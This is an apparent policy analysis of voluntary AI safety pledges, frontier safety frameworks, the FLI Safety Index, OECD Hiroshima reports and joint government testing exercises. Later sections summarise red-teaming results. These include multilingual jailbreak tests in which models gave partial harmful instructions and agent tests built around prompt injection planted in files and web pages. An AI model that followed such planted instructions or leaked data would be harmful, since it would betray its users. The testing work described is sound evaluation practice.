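Companies' own claims of compliance deserve some scepticism. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues had already counted that material under public reporting. Salesforce pointed to its reward scheme for people who find software flaws, but didn't say that the scheme covered its AI systems. The researchers prefer the approach of Anthropic, which has a web page listing each of its commitments beside what it has done about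 them, so readers can at least see what the company thinks it promised.

### The promise to stop

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were narrower than the White House ones and, on paper, much stricter. They concern severe risks from the most capable models. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, sets out what the companies promised to do:

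1. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it.
2. Assess the risks of each frontier model before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
3. Explain which safeguards will keep the risks below the thresholds.
4. If no safeguards can do that, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
5. Publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025.

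The promise to stop could cost a company more than anything else in the four pledges. But each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its government only "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model is below them. A company could technically keep the promise by raising a threshold instead of stopping.

The text also lets the companies' "approaches" to all eight of its numbered paragraphs "evolve", including the fourth, which contains the promise to stop. A company that changes its approach must publicly explain why, but it doesn't need anyone's agreement.

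### Who has published a safety policy

Whether a company has published a framework is at least easy to check. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, keeps a list of these documents, usually called frontier safety policies. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* divided the 20 signatories as follows:

- Published: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.
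- Not published: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.
- Published something else: IBM summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung released a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts IBM and Samsung as failures, which makes eight out of 20. The eight include all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu). In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still found no framework from Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The institute also told Mistral, a French developer, to publish a full framework.

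Twelve of the 20 companies kept the simplest promise, though not all of them on time. The pledge may still have made a difference. METR's first comparison of such policies, in August 2024, covered only three. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, counted at least 12 companies with one, more than half of which had announced theirs in 2025. Companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Naver might never have written one without a summit deadline. But they could also see regulation coming in Europe and California, so the increase can't be credited to the pledge alone.

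### What the policies have in common

Most of the policies are built around capability thresholds. For example, OpenAI's 2025 policy has two levels for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can do all the laboratory engineering for a biological threat without human help. OpenAI promises not to release a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, the policy also requires safeguards during development.

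METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), in its December 2025 version, shows how many of the 12 policies contain each of nine elements:

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on release | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| When to run tests | 9 |
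| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

These policies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. A few companies have interpreted "severe risks" more loosely. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, focuses on malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, and sets no capability thresholds.

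In Seoul, the companies promised to halt both release and development if they couldn't control the risks. Only six of the 20 signatories had a policy with conditions for halting both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's policy had no conditions for halting either.

A count like this shows whether a policy contains an element, but not whether it would have any effect. METR's table lists xAI among the companies with conditions for halting release. Six months later, the Future of Life Institute concluded that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision, which made its thresholds "effectively non-binding". The institute also couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' consent. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews these risks.

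*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the same 12 companies' documents and also found them weak. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score 54%, three times the current median. According to the study, vague wording makes it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

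Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, in September 2023. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

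Anthropic's reason was to avoid slowing development, according to Semafor's headline. The usual argument for making a pause depend on competitors is that if only the most careful developer stopped, the others would build the same dangerous models a few months later, with weaker safeguards. The careful developer would also lose much of its influence over the others and the income that pays for its safety research.

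The Future of Life Institute's reviewers call such changes "moving goalposts" and recommend that Anthropic reverse this one. One of the reviewers, Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, complains that companies used to promise to release new systems only with safety measures to match their capabilities, but now plan to release them "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

Much of the disagreement is about whether a pause by one company would achieve anything, but critics can object to Anthropic's new condition without believing that its rivals would have paused too. A promise to pause only matters when pausing would set the company back, and it would do so most when a competitor is close behind. The new condition releases Anthropic from its promise in that situation. A "significant lead" is also hard for outsiders to measure, so they could rarely show that the company should have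 paused. And if every developer waits for such a lead, at most one of them will ever have to pause.

However, a company is more honest if it withdraws a promise it knows it wouldn't keep. Governments that were relying on Anthropic to pause now know they can't count on that.

Anthropic's rewrite was easy to notice, whereas a quiet revision would have been a clear failure of durability. The rewrite came with a new version number, the press covered it within days, and METR's *Published company policies* lists the earlier versions for comparison. But Anthropic then published versions 3.1 and 3.2 in April, 3.3 in May, and later 3.4. Few outsiders will read that many revisions closely, so a smaller retreat could easily pass unnoticed.

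Publicity also didn't give anyone a formal way to object. The companies that signed in Seoul promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't control, with no exception for a company that has close competitors. If accused of breaking that promise, Anthropic could reply that its approach had "evolved", as the text allows, and no body has the authority to rule on whether it had broken it.

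According to the institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have, like Anthropic, weakened or cancelled their promises to pause. These four are among the six signatories that had conditions for halting both release and development. The institute doesn't grade the other two, Microsoft and G42.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes its Index about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public documents and a survey of the companies. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area from A to F, and the institute averaged their grades. In the table, 4.0 is an A and 0 is an F. The 2025 scores come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

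| Company | Overall grade, July 2026 | Score | Score, July 2025 | Grade for safety frameworks | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.64 | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.10 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 1.76 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.06 | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 0.62 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | – | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.23 | D | No |
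| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 0.37 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | – | F | No |

Most companies' scores rose slightly over the year, while xAI's fell by almost half. The institute changed its indicators between the two editions, so small differences mean little.

The Future of Life Institute gave the companies their lowest grades on existential safety, which concerns their plans for keeping control of systems that could threaten humanity. No company got above a D+. The companies did best on sharing information, where Anthropic got a B+.

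The Index's reviewers grade companies against the reviewers' own idea of good practice, not on whether the companies keep their pledges. That is how Anthropic could come first a few months after dropping its promise to pause. A company that never promised anything could, in principle, get an A.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risks, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. A less worried panel might have given higher grades, especially for existential safety. But the panel's views are less likely to have affected the companies' ranking, or facts such as whether a company has published a framework.

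Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights for anyone to download. The company argues that its customers can add whatever safeguards they need and that outsiders can examine the models. Releasing weights does make a model easier to check, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hadn't published the full safety framework it promised in Seoul.

The Index may have some influence on the companies it grades. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and that few had shown any interest in it at first. He is not a neutral judge of his own project, but five companies voluntarily gave information to an organisation that was likely to criticise them.

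### New Delhi turns to usage and languages

By February 2026, the focus of the summits had shifted to what the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls "the real-world impact of AI", and the pledges had shifted with it. Neither of the two New Delhi commitments is about severe risk.

The companies that signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments promised to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their systems. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* reports that this is meant to help governments make policy on jobs, skills and productivity. The companies also promised to strengthen their testing in languages and cultural settings that developers have neglected. TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names nine of the signatories: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, and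 the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket.

These requests are useful because labour ministries have little data of their own on how workers use chatbots, and a safeguard that works in English may fail in Marathi. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the promise on languages the first of its kind and credit it to years of research and advocacy, but note that it isn't binding.

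The pledge is not very specific. Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* reports that companies remain free to choose their tools and evaluation methods. One developer could hire Marathi-speaking nurses to try realistic medical questions on its model, while another could test its model on a school exam translated by software. Both could say they had strengthened their multilingual testing, but nobody could compare their results.

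It is not yet clear whether the signatories have kept the pledge, and it will be hard to tell even when they publish something. Anthropic had already been releasing data on how people use its Claude models since early 2025, in the Anthropic Economic Index, so another instalment would satisfy the pledge without showing that the pledge had any effect. It would be better evidence if a signatory released such data for the first time, or published test results in a language it had previously ignored.

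### The White House accord of 2026

Seven months later, companies again made a pledge about severe risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes rising concern about the safety of AI models and growing calls for regulation. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Elon Musk for xAI. Microsoft, which had signed the other three pledges, did not sign this one.

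The accord is also far less international than the two summit pledges, because all six companies are American and made their promises to their own government.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main provisions. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that the models don't hack other systems.
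2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the process and receives reports from the others.

The companies also agreed to meet and develop common standards. Like the earlier pledges, the accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

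In some ways this improves on the earlier pledges. The White House commitments of 2023 left it unclear who inside a company was responsible for keeping them, but now a board committee is responsible. If the committee is truly independent of the executives, it could help with the weakness the Future of Life Institute found at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, where executives may have the last word.

But none of the four layers includes a risk threshold or a promise to hold back a dangerous model, both of which the Seoul text had. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what those controls are meant to do, so an auditor could truthfully confirm that a weak control works as designed. The findings go to the board committee, and the four layers don't require the company to show them to the government or the public. Business Standard's *US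 AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing.

It's too early to say whether the six companies will keep their pledges. Outsiders could soon check whether each company has appointed a board committee and an auditor, if it names them. It will be much harder for them to learn whether an auditor's report has ever delayed a release.

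## Company reports under the G7's Hiroshima process

Since February 2025, the G7 has asked AI companies to describe in public how they test their models, who can stop a release and what they do when something goes wrong. They do this through an OECD questionnaire known as the Hiroshima reporting framework. Answering it takes more work than signing a pledge, and can give outsiders statements to check.

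### From the code of conduct to a published report

The questionnaire follows the G7's code of conduct. According to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, an overview by a non-profit that supports the process, the code asks companies to take 11 kinds of action:

1. Identify and reduce risks while developing a model.
2. Watch for weaknesses and misuse after release.
3. Report publicly on what their systems can and can't do.
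4. Share information, including about incidents.
5. Adopt policies for governing AI and managing its risks.
6. Invest in security.
7. Help people to recognise AI-generated content.
8. Research safety.
9. Use AI to address global challenges.
10. Support technical standards.
11. Protect personal data and intellectual property in the data they use.

In March 2024, G7 ministers asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether companies apply the code. Experts from companies, universities and civil society helped draft a questionnaire, and 20 organisations from ten countries tested it that summer, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The first full version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections. The examples below are shortened.

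| Section | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying and evaluating risks | 8 | How do you test whether a model is fit to leave development? |
| Managing risks and securing information | 8 | How do you protect unreleased model weights? |
| Transparency about AI systems | 5 | Do you publish reports on your systems' abilities and limits? |
| Governance and incidents | 8 | Do you share information about incidents, and how? |
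| Recognising AI content | 2 | How can users tell that they are dealing with an AI system? |
| Safety research | 4 | What research do you fund on security, bias and similar matters? |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Do you support education about AI? |

A company fills in the form online and attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff then check that the company is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, they "will not assess or verify the substance" of a report. The OECD publishes the report in full and lists the company, with its logo, under the "HAIP Brand" (Hiroshima AI Process). The listing does not endorse the company or certify that it follows the code.

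As a penalty, the OECD may remove a company from the list if it goes more than a year without reporting, gives false information or behaves in a way that doesn't match its report. But OECD staff don't check the answers, so they would probably need someone else, such as a journalist or a former employee, to tell them about a false one. Removal would only take the company off a web page, which is unlikely to worry a large developer much unless the press covers it.

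The OECD also analyses the reports as a group. It published its first analysis in September 2025 and plans another based on the reports it received by 1 September 2026.

### What the first 24 reports contain

The OECD published the first 19 reports in spring 2025, and had 24 by late November. Nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. None came from Britain, France or Italy, although all three belong to the G7. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon filed reports, as did Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. Meta and xAI did not.

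*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), published jointly by two American research organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, is the most thorough study of these reports. The researchers read all 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed developers, deployers, civil society groups and people who had helped to design the framework.

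The survey isn't representative of the industry, because the researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. About half of the respondents had heard of the framework but didn't know it in detail. Awareness is presumably lower among people who don't follow AI policy.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon all donate to Brookings, and one of the researchers has since joined Amazon's cloud business. The researchers deny that the donations influenced them, and many of their findings are unflattering to large developers.

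The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen companies described their practices across the whole company, ten combined this with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about a specific model. Eight wrote as developers, six wrote as deployers, and the rest mixed the two or took another approach. These differences can make it hard to compare how two companies test their AI, because one may describe a committee while the other describes a model.

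Companies described their red-teaming programmes but rarely gave numbers, such as how often testers got past the safeguards or how well the model scored. Most also failed to separate what they were already doing from what they were planning or trying out. For example, a company that writes that it "uses independent experts to test high-risk systems" could mean a routine it has followed for years or a trial it started last month.

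About a third of the companies relied heavily on links to other documents, and some gave a link in place of an answer. About a third also referred readers back to their earlier answers.

The wording of the OECD's questions was partly responsible. Many questions asked whether a company did something but not what it did, so a company could answer a question about privacy by saying it had a privacy policy. Another question combined risk metrics, channels for reporting incidents and rewards for people who find flaws, which let a company write a paragraph on the rewards and hardly mention the metrics.

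Length is a poor guide to how much a report contains. TELUS Digital, a Canadian technology services company, marked several sections "not applicable" because it doesn't deploy advanced AI systems. Its report was still 43 pages long, the second longest after Microsoft's in Bogen and colleagues' list.

### Why the best-known developers sometimes gave less detail

Bogen and colleagues found that the companies under the most public scrutiny didn't always write the fullest answers, even though they also have the most staff to write them. Some developers of large models wrote at length about their policies but were vague about how these worked in practice. Others gave short, uniform answers that referred readers elsewhere.

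Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is one of the short ones, at ten pages, four fewer than the South Korean school's. In more than 30 of its 39 answers, Anthropic did little more than direct readers to other pages, mostly its Transparency Hub, the part of its website where it describes its safety practices.

Large developers can link to the safety policies and system cards they already publish. They may also worry that critics or lawyers would use any contradiction between those documents and a new description against them. Small companies have less to link to and tended to write out their answers. Linking isn't necessarily evasive, since a short report that links to a hundred-page system card may tell a patient reader more than a long report with no links.

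The company can change the linked page at any time. In April 2025, Anthropic answered a question about how it communicates its risk policies by linking to the section of the Hub on its Responsible Scaling Policy. It has since rewritten that policy, so the link may now lead to a different policy from the one Anthropic was reporting on, whereas a summary in the report would have stayed the same.

Of the seventeen organisations in the task force that advised on the framework's development, fewer than half filed a report. Some of the rest may have had no AI systems to report on, because researchers and civil society groups also helped with the drafting. The others presumably decided that a report wasn't worth the effort or the exposure.

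### One question, answered badly and well

The third question on the form asked companies how they test whether a model is fit to leave development, for example by red-teaming. Anthropic answered in one sentence, referring readers to the "Internal and External Risk Assessments" section of its Hub.

OpenAI reported in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had examined several versions of GPT-4o over a number of months before its launch. It also named outside organisations that had tested its models, including METR, Apollo and the American and British government institutes.

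OpenAI's answer is better, because a reader could ask METR whether it is true. But the figures measure only OpenAI's effort. They don't include how often the testers got harmful answers, or whether their findings ever delayed a launch. GPT-4o was also nearly a year old by then, and OpenAI had already described the testing in detail in the model's system card.

A more useful answer needn't be long. Suppose the software firm that built the bank's customer-service assistant had to answer the same question. It could write something like this (both answers are invented):

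> We conduct rigorous red-teaming with internal and external experts throughout the AI lifecycle. We use the findings to guide our mitigations, and we are committed to continuous improvement.

Or it could write this:

> Before our March release, we paid a security firm to spend three weeks trying to make the assistant reveal other customers' account details. The firm succeeded in 42 of 2,000 attempts (2.1%). Our limit is 0.5%, so our head of risk postponed the release. We changed the filter and the firm tried again, succeeding in 6 of 2,000 attempts (0.3%). We have tested only in English. We plan to test in Spanish by September but have not started. The firm is free to discuss its results with our customers.

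| What a reader needs to know | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did the testers look for? | No information | Leaks of account details |
| What did they find? | No information | 2.1% of attempts succeeded, then 0.3% |
| Did the result change a decision? | It "informs mitigations" | It delayed the release, because it was over a fixed limit |
| What is only a plan? | No information | Testing in Spanish |
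| Who can confirm this? | Nobody | The security firm |

The second answer doesn't settle everything. The software firm chose the 0.5% limit itself and paid the testers. If the testers reused their old attacks in the second round, the new filter may look better than it is, because the firm designed it with those attacks in mind. But the bank can ask about each of these points, which it couldn't do with only the first answer. A criminal also couldn't learn how to carry out an attack from the second answer, so security is a weak excuse for leaving such figures out.

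Publicly admitting a 2.1% failure rate takes some courage. The *HAIP Handbook* (2026), a University of Tokyo guide for organisations preparing a report, encourages such candour, telling them to focus on being honest about their current situation rather than on perfect compliance.

### What companies gained, and why they object to scores

The OECD's first analysis, Perset and Fialho Esposito's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covered 20 of the reports. It mainly describes what companies reported and doesn't verify it. The OECD's summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, lists ten findings, including that larger technology companies paid more attention to risks to society as a whole and that developers of the most capable models had set capability thresholds. Most companies told users when AI was involved, but few had adopted technical tools such as watermarks.

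Companies that sell to consumers published model or system cards, while those that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly in contracts. A business customer may therefore know much more about its supplier's testing than the public does.

Reporting was voluntary, so the companies with the least to show could choose not to take part. Reports from the 20 organizations that did can't support the OECD summary's conclusion that transparency is "becoming a norm, not an exception".

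The summary is more convincing on what happened inside the companies that took part. Several told the OECD that writing their reports had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical staff, lawyers and executives. Such changes can make a report worthwhile even if no outsider reads it. The evidence for these changes is thin, though, because it consists of what companies told the OECD, which runs the framework.

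Researchers in Japan interviewed 11 of the companies about their experience for *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025). Seven were Japanese, and the other four were Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Companies hadn't known whether to write about one AI system or the whole company, or whether their readers were governments, customers or the public. In Japan, the deadline also fell close to the end of the financial year, and staff had trouble getting approval from their management.

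The companies also worried about being scored or ranked on their reports. Participants told the OECD that ranking could penalise honesty and discourage others from taking part. They have a point, because a company that publishes a 2.1% failure rate could rank below one that publishes nothing, and a single ranking of telephone companies, schools and frontier developers wouldn't mean much. Ema and colleagues agree with the companies. They want outsiders to treat submitting a report as good in itself, and recommend letting participants display a HAIP logo.

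A logo without scores would give every participant the same credit, however little it had written, which is the weakness Potoski and Prakash describe in voluntary programmes. It would also give careful companies less reason to take part. Bogen and colleagues point out that a company with strong practices gains little if outsiders can't see that it is ahead of others, but also that companies may resist comparison because it would expose gaps in their practices.

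Whoever scores the reports can avoid punishing honesty by giving points for disclosing a result, whether it is good or bad.

### An index that outsiders score

For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities choose 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a developer discloses how much computing power it used to train its main model. They judge from the available evidence whether the developer has disclosed enough to earn each point. The developer can't choose which questions to answer at length, as it can in a Hiroshima report, and it gets no points for describing its values.

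The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025. Part of the fall may have come from changes to the index, because the researchers had added indicators and scored companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Developers were especially secretive about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models.

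IBM scored highest in that edition, with 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney tied for last with 14. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored in the middle. IBM wasn't among the 24 organisations that had filed Hiroshima reports by then, so a missing report doesn't prove that a company is secretive.

The index measures disclosure, so a developer could score well by being open about a dangerous model. Each indicator is worth one point, although some matter far more to public safety than others. A fixed list designed for model developers would be useless for most of the other organisations that file Hiroshima reports.

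### Flexible or comparable reports

The case for flexible reports is that they bring in more organisations. The first 24 reports came from 18 large organisations, three medium-sized ones and three with fewer than ten employees. If the OECD had required benchmark scores and an outside audit, most of the small ones and some of the large ones would probably have stayed away. An open form also lets a company describe something the OECD hadn't thought to ask about.

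But flexibility has drawbacks even for small companies, which have to work out what to include and how to present it. Bogen and colleagues heard that this could discourage otherwise interested companies. Clear questions and examples of good answers would save them time and make their reports easier to compare.

Bogen and colleagues ask companies to disclose whether an outsider has checked any part of their report, and if so who, when and with what findings. This would let readers tell the verified parts from the rest. The researchers don't ask for every report to be audited, which would be more expensive. They also suggest asking companies for more numbers and for a clear distinction between measures in place and measures planned.

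Reports should include more detail from frontier developers than from small firms. A ten-person firm may learn a lot from filling in the form, but few outsiders need to compare the firm with its rivals. Thousands of businesses build on a frontier developer's models, and they need to know how its testing compares with that of other developers. Strict questions for the few frontier developers seem worth the risk that one will refuse to answer, since customers and governments could learn something from the refusal.

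The OECD can't make anyone answer. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers could take good reports into account when choosing suppliers or partners. CAIDP wants G7 governments to turn the code's principles into enforceable law.

### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a new version of the questionnaire in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The OECD (2026) says the new version is meant to attract more participants, especially small and medium-sized businesses.

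Under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, companies now begin by marking whether they are model developers, application developers or deployers, and symbols show which questions the OECD recommends for each. The question about the sources of training data, for example, is aimed at model developers, so a bank that uses a supplier's model could leave it to the supplier. Many questions start with boxes to tick, followed by space for an explanation.

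New questions cover AI agents, systems that can plan and act with some independence, for example by making purchases or sending messages. Companies can tick boxes to report that they limit the tools an agent may use, require a person to approve sensitive actions, or keep a log of what the agent does. They can also tick "not currently implemented", which lets them admit a gap without having to explain it in writing.

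The OECD has also tied some questions to the Seoul and New Delhi commitments, so companies now have a regular place to account for both. It asks how companies decide that a severe risk is "unreasonable", referring to the thresholds in the Seoul commitments. It also asks whether companies publish data on how people use their systems and whether they test in neglected languages, two questions that draw on the New Delhi commitments.

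The new questions on testing are a partial improvement. A company can tick separate boxes for its own red-teaming and for red-teaming by independent outsiders, and is asked whether any government institutes in the Network took part. Readers can then count how many companies use outside testers, which was hard to do with the old reports. But a company that hired one tester for an afternoon can tick the same box as one that hired 100 for several months.

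A follow-up question covers who has the authority to release a model, what evidence they must have and who has to sign off, which is closer to what readers need. The software firm's second answer would fit well there. The form still has fields for the metrics a company uses but none for its scores, so a company can fill it in without publishing any results.

The OECD recommends that model developers and application developers answer its question about receiving and passing on incident reports. Others, including deployers such as the bank, may answer it "where relevant". The bank would hear about a faulty assistant first, but it could easily skip the question.

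It is debatable whether the form is simpler. It still has at least 29 numbered questions, many in several parts, though ticking boxes is quicker than writing long answers. Bogen and colleagues had suggested a separate, lighter form for organisations that struggle with some of the questions, so that the OECD wouldn't have to lower its expectations for everyone else. The OECD instead kept a single form and sorted the questions by role, so a small application developer sees much the same questions as a large one.

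When the OECD announced the new form, more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it. They include OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, which had reported before, and the developers Cohere and Mistral, which were not among the first 24 to report. Mistral's answer on severe risks should be worth reading because the company had still not published the full safety framework it promised in Seoul. However, Mistral may not have to reveal much, since companies without formal thresholds can describe their general decision-making instead.

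Anthropic, Meta and xAI were not on the list. Anthropic's absence is more surprising than the other two, because it had filed a report in the first round. It could still file without a pledge, because the OECD accepts reports at any time.

The OECD encouraged companies to file by 1 September 2026. Its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page says that reports received by that date will be used in an analysis, but it isn't yet clear how many companies filed or when the analysis will appear. The most useful reports will be those from companies that also filed in 2025, because anyone can compare the two and see whether the second contains any results.

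## Joint international tests of AI models

In a joint testing exercise, several of the Network's government institutes test the same models and write up the results, whereas a company that answers the OECD's questionnaire describes its own testing. The institutes can also test in languages that a developer's staff may not speak.

The Network has published three of these exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of what each institute did, is the source for the first exercise below and for some details of the other two.

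| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | General pilot | Safeguards in different languages; hacking | Agents: leaks and fraud; hacking |
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore and Japan; UK for hacking | Singapore; UK for hacking |
| Main models | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B (languages) | Six models, labelled A to F |
| Languages | 14 in one of three tests | 10 | 9 |
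| Who ran the models | The three leaders | Singapore, with repeats by Japan and Australia; UK for hacking | Singapore, with variations by France and Korea; UK, EU and Australia for hacking |
| Who scored the answers | The leaders, with their own tools | One AI judge and the institutes' staff (languages) | Two AI judges and the institutes' staff (leaks and fraud) |

In the pilot, the American institute gave Llama a general-knowledge test in 14 languages. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

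The second exercise tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and ways to trick a model into ignoring its rules (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). Safeguards were usually slightly weaker than in English. In Malay, Kiswahili and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions.

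An AI judge, a language model that marks another model's answers, did the first round of scoring. The institutes' staff then checked its marks. Adan and colleagues report that the judge and the staff disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese.

### How the third exercise worked

The third exercise moved from chatbots to agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, set out the steps for the tests on leaks and fraud:

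1. The institutes chose tasks from seven public test sets. Some of the tasks were questions for chatbots, so the institutes turned "how can I do this" into "do this for me". Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud.
2. They gave the agents imitation tools, so an agent could try to send money without moving any.
3. They translated 156 tasks and 132 tools from English into eight languages: Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. They had to decide which parts of the tools' computer code a programmer in each country would really write in the local language.
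4. Singapore ran each task once per language on its testing platform, Moonshot, with two models acting as agents. Model A was large and closed, meaning that its developer had not released the weights. Model B was smaller and had open weights.
5. Two other models, C and D, judged the full record of what each agent had planned, done and answered.
6. Staff at the institutes judged the same records. Singapore kept the AI judges' verdicts on a separate sheet so that they wouldn't influence the staff.

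In 93 of the 156 tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused outright. In another 38, the user made a harmless request, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained an attacker's instructions. To pass, the agent had to ignore or reject those instructions without refusing the user's request.

The other 25 tasks were harmless but easy to handle carelessly. In one, a user asked the agent to post tweets from a file, and one tweet contained a password. The agent could pass by leaving out the password or asking the user what to do.

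### Pass rates and disagreement rates

Seah and colleagues use two main measures:

- Pass rate = tasks that human annotators marked as a pass ÷ all tasks
- Disagreement rate (they call it the discrepancy rate) = tasks on which an AI judge and the humans disagreed about pass or fail ÷ tasks that the humans were able to mark

Suppose the annotators pass an agent on 70 of 156 tasks, fail it on 80, and can't judge the other six because a tool crashed. The pass rate is 70 out of 156, or 45%. If an AI judge disagrees with the annotators on 45 of the 150 tasks they marked, the disagreement rate is 30%. The six unjudged tasks lower the pass rate because they count toward its total, but they are left out of the disagreement rate.

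| Model | Role | Measure | Range across languages | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agent | Pass rate | 33–57% | 46% |
| B | Agent | Pass rate | 14–35% | 23% |
| C | Judge | Disagreement with humans | 15–36% | – |
| D | Judge | Disagreement with humans | 23–41% | – |

These models are now well over a year old, so we can infer little about current agents from the pass rates. The institutes' lessons about testing are still useful.

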